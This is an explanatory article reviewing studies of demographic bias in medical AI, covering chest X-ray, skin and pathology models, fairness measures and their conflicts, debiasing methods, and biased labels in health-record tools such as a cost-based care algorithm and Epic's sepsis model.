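A vision-language model learns by matching images with written text, so its developers don't need to give it disease labels. In theory, errors in those labels should therefore affect it less. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one such model, CheXzero, on five collections of chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam. Its developers had trained it on X-rays from Boston and the radiologists' reports on them.

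On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as or better than three radiologists, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its underdiagnosis rate differed more than the radiologists' did between women and men, between the oldest and youngest adults, and between Black and white patients. The difference was especially large between white men and Black women.

A comparison with doctors helps show how much of a gap might be due to the images themselves. If the disease were harder to see in some groups, the radiologists should have struggled too. But the sample is small. About 5% of the images in the whole Stanford collection are of Black patients, which would be roughly 36 of the 666, and only those with the condition count towards an underdiagnosis rate. The paper's p-values are extremely small, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same images,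 and resampling cannot make up for having too few patients.

In the far larger Boston collection, CheXzero missed illness most often in women, Black patients and adults under 40, much as the 2021 models had. Its underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well in the Spanish collection, where doctors had labelled 39,053 images by hand. The gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of these findings, and the gap between young and old adults exceeded 20 points for 45. The most extreme figures are doubtful. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes, which go into the windpipe through the neck, was 100 points, meaning the model found every tube in one age group and none in the other. But only 163 images showed such a tube, and one age group may have had very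 few of them.

Training a model without disease labels did not reliably reduce the gaps between patient groups. CheXzero, which was trained this way, had smaller gaps than a conventional model on the Boston test images, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections.

### Skin and tissue

Skin tone changes how a lesion looks in a photograph, so we might expect dermatology tools to be less accurate for some skin tones. Most studies classify skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest) to type VI (the darkest). In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) pooled the six studies in their review that reported results separately by skin tone. The AUC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Across all 18 studies in the review, the gap between settings was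 slightly larger, with an AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 for smartphone images.

Some tools do much worse on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues tested three algorithms on Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The algorithms had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.50 to 0.57, close to guessing, on the darkest.

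*Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, on 324 images of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model's sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were both significantly lower in skin types III to VI, the darker types, than in types I and II. A stricter threshold for calling a lesion melanoma cannot explain this, because it would lower sensitivity but not specificity.

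Age affects the performance of skin-image models and chest X-ray models differently. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained models on sets of skin images with controlled mixes of ages. The models always did best on younger patients, even when most of the training images came from older patients. Chest X-ray models, however, usually missed more illness in younger patients.

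Gaps in pathology tools were more surprising, because pathologists don't expect to see a patient's race or sex in a slice of tumour. Caruso, in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, describes a Harvard-led study from December 2025 that tested four models on slides from 20 types of cancer. The models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and types of breast cancer in younger patients. Their performance differed significantly by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports that a 2024 study also found standard pathology models performed unequally between groups of patients.

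Kun-Hsing Yu, who led the 2025 study, attributes the errors to models picking up and relying on demographic information from the slides. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) caution in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* that a performance gap alone does not show that this is the cause.

### Tests that found no gap

The Harvard-led study found no significant gap in about 71% of its tasks, and several other tests have found none at all. But reviews present gaps as the usual result. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, from 2024, covers studies of the brain, breast, chest, heart and skin, and mentions only one that found no trend, a study of skin tone. Researchers may be more likely to publish when they find a gap, so the number of papers reporting gaps is weak evidence of how common gaps are.

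The largest test that found no clear gap was in breast screening. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a 2026 UK study, compared reading mammograms with and without AI in 45,602 women. It divided them by age, ethnicity, local deprivation, breast density and other characteristics, and found no notable difference between the two methods in any group. The AI method's sensitivity was 6 points lower in women with no recorded ethnicity, but that group had only 83 cancers and the difference could be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues also reported no systematic disparity between demographic groups in their UK evaluation of Google's system.

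The 2026 study compared AI with human readers within each group. The comparison shows that AI probably did not put any large group at a new disadvantage. With either method, cancer may still be harder to find in some women than in others.

Some skin studies have found no gap either. Raumanns and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Sies and colleagues tested a skin cancer tool already on the market. The tool's training data included more men than women, but it performed about equally well for both sexes on a balanced test set.

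In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (2026), Shah and Agarwal tested four phone apps, including ChatGPT running GPT-4o, on 102 of the Stanford skin photographs. The apps together missed more than half of all the cancers. They found 43% of cancers in the lightest skin, 56% in the middle group and 41% in the darkest, but these differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4o found 9 of 17 cancers in both the lightest and the darkest skin, and 12 of 17 in the middle group.

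Outside imaging, *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (June 2026) checked a model's calibration by race and sex. The predicted number of cardiovascular events equalled the observed number in Black, white, female and male patients. The model's AUC was slightly higher in Black patients (0.71) than in white patients (0.69), but the difference was well within the margin of error.

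### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement is about which error to count. The heart study measured calibration, but a tool that is well calibrated in every group can still underdiagnose some groups more than others. The tool in the faint-shadow example estimated risk correctly for both the older and the younger patient, yet it missed more illness in the young.

Even when a tool has the same underdiagnosis rate in two groups, its all-clears can be wrong more often in the group where disease is more common. For example, a tool might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients. If 100 people in the first group are ill, the tool clears 820 people, of whom 10 are ill (1.2%). If 300 in the second group are ill, it clears 660, of whom 30 are ill (4.5%). The underdiagnosis rate is 10% in both groups, but an all-clear is almost four times as likely to be wrong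 in the second.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the choice of error measure changed which groups fared worse in their data. Women and younger patients had higher underdiagnosis rates, but the model's all-clears were more often right for them than for men and older patients. When disease rates differ between groups, only a perfect tool can equalise the share of ill people it misses, the share of healthy people it flags and the share of its all-clears that are wrong. An evaluator therefore has to decide which inequality matters most for the tool's intended use.

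The threshold can have just as large an effect. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, published in August 2026, describes a model for detecting obstructed airways on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 32 points lower in Asian patients than in white patients, and its specificity was 14 points higher. Sensitivity was also 46 points lower in patients aged 18 to 44 than in those aged 65 to 74, again with higher specificity. The condition was rarer in both the Asian and the younger patients. The model would appear severely biased against Asian patients if only sensitivity were reported, and biased in their favour if only specificity were reported. Comparing AUCs avoids this problem but can hide a gap that affects patients at the threshold their hospital uses.

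Even random labelling errors affect the results. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) points out that a model seems to make more mistakes in a group with more labelling errors, even if it assesses those patients as well as other patients. In standard chest X-ray collections, the oldest patients have the most labelling errors. When radiologists checked the labelling software's "no finding" label on part of the Stanford data, it scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such errors are one reason to give weight to the skin studies that used biopsies.

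Many of the groups are also too small for a firm answer. A tool that finds 9 of 17 cancers could have a true sensitivity from about 28% to 77%, so Shah and Agarwal's study could easily have missed a large gap. To reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a study needs about 200 ill patients in each group. In the UK breast study, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Small samples can also produce gaps by chance, especially when researchers examine dozens of findings and highlight the largest.

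How researchers group patients also matters, but it does not explain why Housley and colleagues disagree with Shah and Agarwal about GPT-4o. Housley and colleagues compared skin types I and II with all darker skin, while Shah and Agarwal used three groups. Regrouping Shah and Agarwal's results to match gives a sensitivity of 62% in darker skin and 53% in lighter skin, the opposite of what Housley and colleagues found. More likely reasons are the choice of images, the small numbers and the difference between melanoma and skin cancer in general.

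In other cases, how patients are grouped clearly changes the result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) measured the gap in sensitivity between skin-tone groups for three models, first with three groups and then with six. The gaps grew from 26 to 35 points, from 10 to 20 and from 22 to 29. If the gap is the difference between the best and worst groups, splitting the groups can only widen it or leave it unchanged, because a broad group's average hides the extremes within it. Gaps from studies with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable.

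The Fitzpatrick scale is a doubtful basis for these groups. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025) notes that the scale is meant to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, not its colour. Critics also object that it draws finer distinctions among light skin tones than among dark ones. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found that how finely skin tones are grouped also matters when developers train a model. They recommend replacing the scale with one that better covers the range of human skin.

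## Where does demographic bias come from, and can it be removed?

A fairness gap can have several causes. More images of Black patients may help if the model was trained on too few of them. But if doctors have often missed a disease in Black patients, more images with the same faulty labels will reinforce the mistake.

### Scarce patients, faulty labels and altered images

Some groups are scarce in the training data. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two darkest skin types account for less than 13% of the images in Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of skin photographs. Scarcity does the most harm when a disease looks different in the underrepresented group. Psoriasis is often salmon pink on light skin and greyish or violet on dark skin, so a model trained mostly on light skin has few chances to learn how it looks on dark skin. Whole regions can be missing too. *AI pitfalls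 and what not to do* cites a review of papers from 2015 to 2019 that found their US imaging data came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 states.

A shortage of data from one group does not explain every gap between groups. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used a sample of the Boston X-rays in which 47% of the images were of women. Yet models trained on the Boston collection have missed more illness in women than in men.

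A model trained on past diagnoses can learn to repeat their errors. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* lists unequal referral and delayed diagnosis among the patterns that models can learn from medical records. Suppose doctors record a disease in 90 of every 100 ill men but in only 70 of every 100 equally ill women. A model trained on these diagnoses fits them best by giving women lower scores than men for the same signs of disease, provided it can tell women's X-rays from men's. Otherwise, it gives both the same score. A model can also become biased if it is trained on a poor stand-in for illness, such as the cost of a patient's care.

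Differences in disease rates can produce a gap even if every label is right, as the faint-shadow example showed. In the Stanford collection, Black patients are on average 5 to 8 years younger than white and Asian patients, and 33% of Black patients' X-rays show fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% of white patients' X-rays.

Another possible cause is image quality, which AI now affects. The FDA has cleared more than 80 devices that use AI to clean up noisy images, such as low-dose X-rays and fast MRI scans. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) added noise to Stanford chest X-rays, cleaned them with three kinds of model and ran a diagnostic model on the results. The gap in error rates between the sexes grew significantly in 8 of the 36 combinations of condition and cleaning model, and shrank significantly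 in none. The age gap grew in 4 and shrank in 8. Most changes were small compared with the gaps the diagnostic model already had, though some were about 5 percentage points. Retraining the cleaning models for fairness, by two methods, made little difference.

### Models that recognise race

The remaining possible source of bias is demographic encoding, which is information about race, sex or age in a model's internal features (the numbers it computes from an image before it produces a score). Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that models can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from a medical image alone. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the hospital and the racial group. For telling Black patients from white ones, it was 0.87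 and 0.90 on two outside sets of chest CT scans. On mammograms from the same source as the training images, it was 0.81.

In their study of CheXzero, Yang and colleagues gave three experienced radiologists 480 chest X-rays and asked them for each patient's race, sex and age. The model's features contained more information about these traits than the radiologists could identify from the images.

Gichoya and colleagues looked for an obvious explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Disease labels reached 0.61 at best, and breast density combined with age also reached 0.61. A model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The image models could still predict race easily after the team removed the brightest parts of the X-ray, which are mostly bone, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth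 of the image as with all of it. They also performed well after the team filtered out so much coarse structure that its radiologists could not tell the images were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can make a model "colourblind" by removing information about race from the images.

The result does not extend to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) found that models could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. The models' limited success with race seemed to come from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups, and it did not carry over well to another institution. The way technicians take an image may also affect how AI recognizes race. William Lotter, who also worked on the image-cleaning study, reported in 2024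 that it does so in chest X-rays, and that correcting for it reduced underdiagnosis bias.

Gichoya and colleagues say that a model's ability to recognise race is not itself the problem, and that they did not establish any new gaps in diagnosis. They still conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but their experiments do not show this.

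### Does a model use what it encodes?

To test whether a trained disease model encodes race, researchers usually freeze everything except its last layer, which combines the features into a score. They replace that layer with a new one and train it to predict race. If this works, the features contain information about race. Gichoya and colleagues ran this test on a disease model and could predict race from its features.

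Glocker and colleagues explain why passing this test does not prove that the disease model uses race. Suppose a disease raises two measurements by the same amount, while being male raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Adding the measurements cancels the effect of sex and gives a disease score, while subtracting them cancels the effect of disease and gives a sex score. The patient's sex can therefore be determined perfectly from the measurements, even though the disease score does not depend on it. If race and disease are closely correlated in the model's features, however, it may be impossible to separate them, and a model that detects one will partly detect the other.

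A more direct test is to remove the information and measure how the diagnosis changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 Boston X-rays, six models, ten findings and 24 patient characteristics. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of each model's features that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, then trained a new last layer to detect each finding.

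| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the features | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to detect from the features, but removing information about it hardly affected diagnostic performance. Heart failure was harder to detect, but removing information about it reduced performance much more because heart failure is medically related to several of the findings. The strength of the statistical link between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in how much performance fell.

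Kim and colleagues then removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and age together. The AUC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between the sexes and between age groups did not narrow. The racial gap in AUC averaged 0.069, far larger than the effect of removing race, and it varied with how common each finding was in each group.

This is good evidence that a model can encode demographic information without using it, but it does not rule out encoding as a cause of underdiagnosis. The method removed only the information that a linear formula could detect, and afterward a more flexible model could still identify sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also measured gaps in AUC, and groups with similar AUCs can still have different rates of underdiagnosis at the decision threshold.

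### Closing the gap at one hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured encoding and underdiagnosis in the same models. They trained 3,456 of them on the Boston X-rays, with three runs for each combination of four labels ("no finding", fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four patient groupings (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods and 12 settings per method.

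The researchers used the frozen-model test to measure how well each model's features predicted the patient's group, then compared the result with the model's fairness gap in missed illness. That gap reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Models whose features predicted the group better tended to have larger gaps. The correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung.

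*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) had proposed this kind of correlation as a test for shortcuts. Such a correlation is stronger evidence than finding encoding in a single model, but it doesn't prove that encoding caused the gaps, because a training setting could increase both. Each correlation also covers only one label and one way of grouping patients, so it uses at most 216 of the 3,456 models.

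The next step was to try to close the gaps. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all patients, so errors in a small group have little effect on the result. Yang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives:

- Resampling draws images from small groups more often, so that the model trains on each group equally.
- Worst-group training gives extra weight to the group with the highest error, so that the model improves most where it does worst.
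- Adversarial removal adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the model's features. Developers train the second network to predict the group as well as possible, and the main model to detect disease while making those predictions fail.

These corrections worked at the hospital that supplied the training data. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Worst-group training and adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC, but resampling helped only in some cases.

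The corrections had a drawback that the AUC did not reflect. Among the "no finding" models, those with smaller gaps between groups in missed illness tended to have larger gaps in calibration (the correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race). A model could therefore miss illness equally often in young and old patients but give less reliable risk estimates for one of those groups.

### Fairness at the next hospital

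Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections, from the US, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere too, but fairness transferred less consistently. For detecting fluid around the lungs, fairness across age groups in Boston was strongly correlated with fairness elsewhere (0.98). For detecting collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and demographic grouping, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive one.

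A gap between groups can also appear when a model is tested on X-rays from another hospital. Yang and colleagues trained a model with no fairness correction on the Stanford X-rays. At Stanford, its underdiagnosis rate (the share of ill patients it labelled healthy) was 0.1 percentage points lower in women than in men, which is effectively no difference. On the Boston X-rays, the rate was 3.2 points higher in women. It had risen by 3.9 points in women and only 0.8 in men.

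The gap between two groups' error rates at a new hospital equals the gap at the original hospital plus the difference in how much each group's error rate changes. A developer can bring the original gap to zero but cannot measure the difference in changes without data from the new hospital. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, quotes Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advising hospitals to evaluate outside models on their own data and to train their own models if they have enough of it.

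Developers with no data from the new hospital can still choose between models. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for picking one of the models with nearly the best AUC in Boston, testing each rule over 42 combinations of outside collection, label and grouping. On average, picking the model that encoded the least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest gaps elsewhere, though Trafton describes its advantage over worst-group training as slight. As in the CheXzero study, the tiny p-values appear to come from resampling and overstate the certainty. An average over 42 combinations also doesn't guarantee the same result at a single hospital.

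### When removal creates new bias

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, September 2026) proves that removing all of a model's encoding of demographic information is not best when disease rates differ between groups, even if reducing it helps.

Complete removal means that the features have the same distribution in every group, and so do the scores, which depend only on the features. The tool must then flag the same share of every group. Suppose 20 of 100 patients in group A are ill and 10 of 100 in group B. A perfect tool would flag 20 and 10. A tool that must flag equal shares might flag 15 in each. At best, it would miss 5 of the 20 ill patients in group A and flag 5 healthy patients in group B. Its underdiagnosis rate would be 25% in group A and zero in group B, while the perfect tool would have no gap. In general, the two groups' overall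 error rates must add up to at least the difference between their disease rates, which here is 10 percentage points.

A milder version removes group differences separately among ill patients and among healthy ones. The tool can then flag more people in the group with more disease while having the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. If disease rates differ, however, it still cannot be calibrated within each group, except in special cases such as a perfect tool. It can also hide medical differences. If ill patients in one group usually have more advanced disease, the model has to represent severe cases in that group like mild cases in the other.

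Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the X-rays, they removed half of the ill women from the Stanford data to make the disease rates more unequal. The table gives the results for detecting fluid in the lungs, with gaps between women and men in percentage points.

| Training | AUC for disease | AUC for predicting sex from the features | Gap in error rates | Gap in positive predictive value | Gap in calibration |
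|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Removal across all patients | 0.83 | 0.62 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Removal among ill and healthy separately | 0.83 | 0.60 | 2 | 13 | 7 |

On these X-rays, removing demographic information reduced the gap in error rates and barely changed the AUC, but it introduced bias in the positive predictive value and calibration. In a non-medical Dutch dataset, removal across all people did increase the gap in error rates, from 5 to 31 points, and cut the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Removal was also more thorough there, leaving an AUC of 0.52 for predicting the group, which is close to guessing.

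This helps reconcile the paper with the results of Yang and colleagues. Parikh and colleagues found that ordinary models encode more about a patient's group than the diagnosis requires, and that reducing this excess can help. They suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from removal because their methods did not remove everything. Reducing this encoding is therefore most likely to help if the model keeps nearly all of its accuracy and the hospital mainly cares about unequal rates of missed illness. Removal is likely to do harm if it is nearly complete and disease rates differ between groups, or if doctors rely on risk estimates meaning the same thing in every group.

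If a new hospital differs only in its disease rates, and ill and healthy patients in each group look the same as before, the milder version keeps its equal error rates, but removal across all patients can lose the equal shares it was meant to produce. If the new hospital's scanners change how the images look, neither version is guaranteed to keep its result.

Some demographic information belongs in a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should rely on sex to the extent that sex affects the risk. They are less sure about race, which may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and differently in different places.

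The newest results suggest that demographic bias can be partly removed. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed the linear traces of age, sex and race from the features of two existing models. The gap in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and those aged 60 to 80 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with the first model and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the second. The AUC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. But while the first model had originally missed less illness in patients over 80 than in those aged 60 to 80, it missed more in the over-80s after the removal. The tests used Stanford patients whose images had also been used to fit the removal method, so they don't show how well it would work at another hospital.

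Developers sometimes report success at removing demographic information from a model. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, reduced the demographic structure in a model's features by 59% on a measure they devised, with a slight loss of AUC. This result concerns what the model encodes, which Kim and colleagues showed can be only loosely related to its diagnoses.

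Another approach is to add AI-generated images to the training data. Li and colleagues generated images of scarce combinations of disease and group, then trained diagnostic models on real and generated images together. They report fairness improvements of 96% for skin photographs, 80% for chest X-rays and 35% for brain scans. When experts chose which of two images, one generated and one real, better showed the disease, they picked the generated one in 85% of comparisons for skin, 55% for chest X-rays and 25% for brain scans. The fairness figures draw on four measures, including whether the model flags equal shares of each group. As the example of groups A and B shows, an accurate tool can score badly on that measure.

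### Measures that cannot all be equal

Fairness measures conflict even if nobody alters the model, and the conflict affects both positive and negative results. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. The disease rate is 20% in the first group and 10% in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
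| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The tool misses one in five ill patients in both groups, so by that measure it is fair. But if every flagged patient has a biopsy, a third of the biopsies in the first group are unnecessary, compared with more than half in the second.

The odds that a flagged patient is ill equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 80% to 10%, or 8. The odds before the test are 1 to 4 in the first group and 1 to 9 in the second, so the odds for flagged patients are 2 to 1 and 8 to 9. The second group would need a ratio of 18 to reach odds of 2 to 1.

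A stricter threshold in the second group could raise the tool's positive predictive value there, but it would miss more disease. If sensitivity fell to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 3.3%, the tool would flag 60 ill patients and 30 healthy ones, giving a positive predictive value of 67%, as in the first group. The same share of biopsies would then be unnecessary in both groups, but the tool would miss 40% of the ill patients in the second group, compared with 20% in the first.

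Only a perfect tool would avoid this conflict. Yang and colleagues advise choosing the measure to suit the use. For a tool that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans, missed illness matters most. If a positive result leads straight to an invasive procedure, the positive predictive value deserves more weight.

### Separate thresholds and levelling down

Hospitals can also leave the model unchanged and use a different threshold for each group. In the faint-shadow example, younger patients with the shadow had a 50% risk and fell below the threshold of 60%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 40% for younger patients, it finds the ill ones the tool used to miss, and the risk estimates stay just as accurate. Parikh and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds after training if there is no need to remove the information from the features.

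The drawback is that patients with the same risk get different care. At a 50% risk, an older patient is cleared while a younger one has more tests. By the reasoning of Van Calster and colleagues, the 60% threshold for older patients accepts up to 2 false alarms for every 3 true cases, while the 40% threshold for younger patients accepts up to 3 for every 2. The hospital is therefore treating false alarms as less important, relative to missed disease, in younger patients. There may be a good medical reason for this, such as early treatment giving younger patients more extra years of life, but making two percentages match is not one.

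To set separate thresholds, a hospital must know each patient's group and have enough ill patients in each one. It may have to repeat the work when it changes scanners. Using race raises a further difficulty because a patient's care would depend on a category that Gichoya and colleagues define as social, political and legal.

Adjusting thresholds cannot make up for a model that ranks patients less accurately in one group. Suppose a tool detects 90% of ill patients in one group and 80% in the other, with a specificity of 90% in both. The quickest way to equalise the detection rates is to make the tool miss more disease in the first group. If that group has 100 ill patients, 10 more of them go undiagnosed, and nobody in the second group is better off.

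Critics call this "levelling down". Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates often has this effect, and Parikh and colleagues found that even the milder kind of removal risks it. The objection is hard to answer in medicine, because a missed cancer in one group does not help anyone in another. It does not apply to better labels, more images or worst-group training that reduces errors in the worst-served group.

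A fairness gap alone is not enough to tell whether levelling down has happened. Askari and Golnari measured a fall from 16.7 to 5.4 points, which could mean that the model missed less illness in patients under 40, missed more in those aged 60 to 80, or both. Judging a correction therefore requires each group's error rates from before and after it.

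## What goes wrong when the tool reads patient records?

A patient record contains only what staff chose to test, write down and bill for, whereas a chest X-ray shows the lungs regardless of what the doctor suspected. A model that reads records can therefore learn to predict what doctors do instead of how ill the patient is, and it can rate patients as healthy because they received little care.

In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much staff decisions reveal about patients. Using records from two Boston hospitals, they predicted whether patients would survive three years, either from the result of a laboratory test or from when staff had ordered it. Timing can be informative because a blood test ordered at three in the morning often means that staff are worried about the patient. For 118 of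 174 tests, the timing was the better predictor.

A model that relies on such clues can do well in a test and still be of little use. If its warning depends on a blood culture that a doctor has just ordered, the doctor already suspects an infection.

A record with no diabetes diagnosis may belong to someone without diabetes or to someone who hasn't been tested, and the model receives the same blank in both cases. People who struggle to see a doctor have more missing diagnoses, so their records make them look healthier than they are.

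### When cost stands in for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found a large error of this kind in a commercial tool. US health systems used the tool to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

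The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, using the tool's inputs and scores and the patients' later health and costs. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

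The error came from the label the developers trained the tool to predict, which was the next year's medical costs. Race was not among the tool's inputs. Cost is a convenient label because insurers record it and care for ill people costs more on average. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the team points to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination. Black patients had more illnesses than white patients, but fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) and more emergency visits (0.35 compared with 0.19).

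The tool looked fair when judged by cost, the outcome it was trained to predict. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541, compared with $34,059 for white patients. A hospital that checked the tool's calibration by race would have found nothing wrong unless it also questioned whether the tool should be predicting cost.

The team then trained new models on the hospital's data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

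The paper's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses from the year the tool was supposed to predict, which no model could know in advance, so the smaller figure of 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

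Doctors made the final choice, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The count of illnesses also comes from records, so it probably misses some illness in patients with less access to care and may understate the gap. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one tool at one hospital. However, Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the tool's maker repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. The maker and the researchers then built a version that predicted a combination of cost and illness, which cut the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

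Later researchers have used the case to study how to choose labels and inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing possible labels before anyone builds a full model. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that when the label is biased, adding inputs can make the selection worse. For instance, the number of past appointments may help a model predict cost mainly because it reflects how easily a patient can get care.

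### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%), so 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports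 AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

One likely cause was that the model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested how such clues affect predictions in *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment*. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the team also excluded predictions made after staff had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

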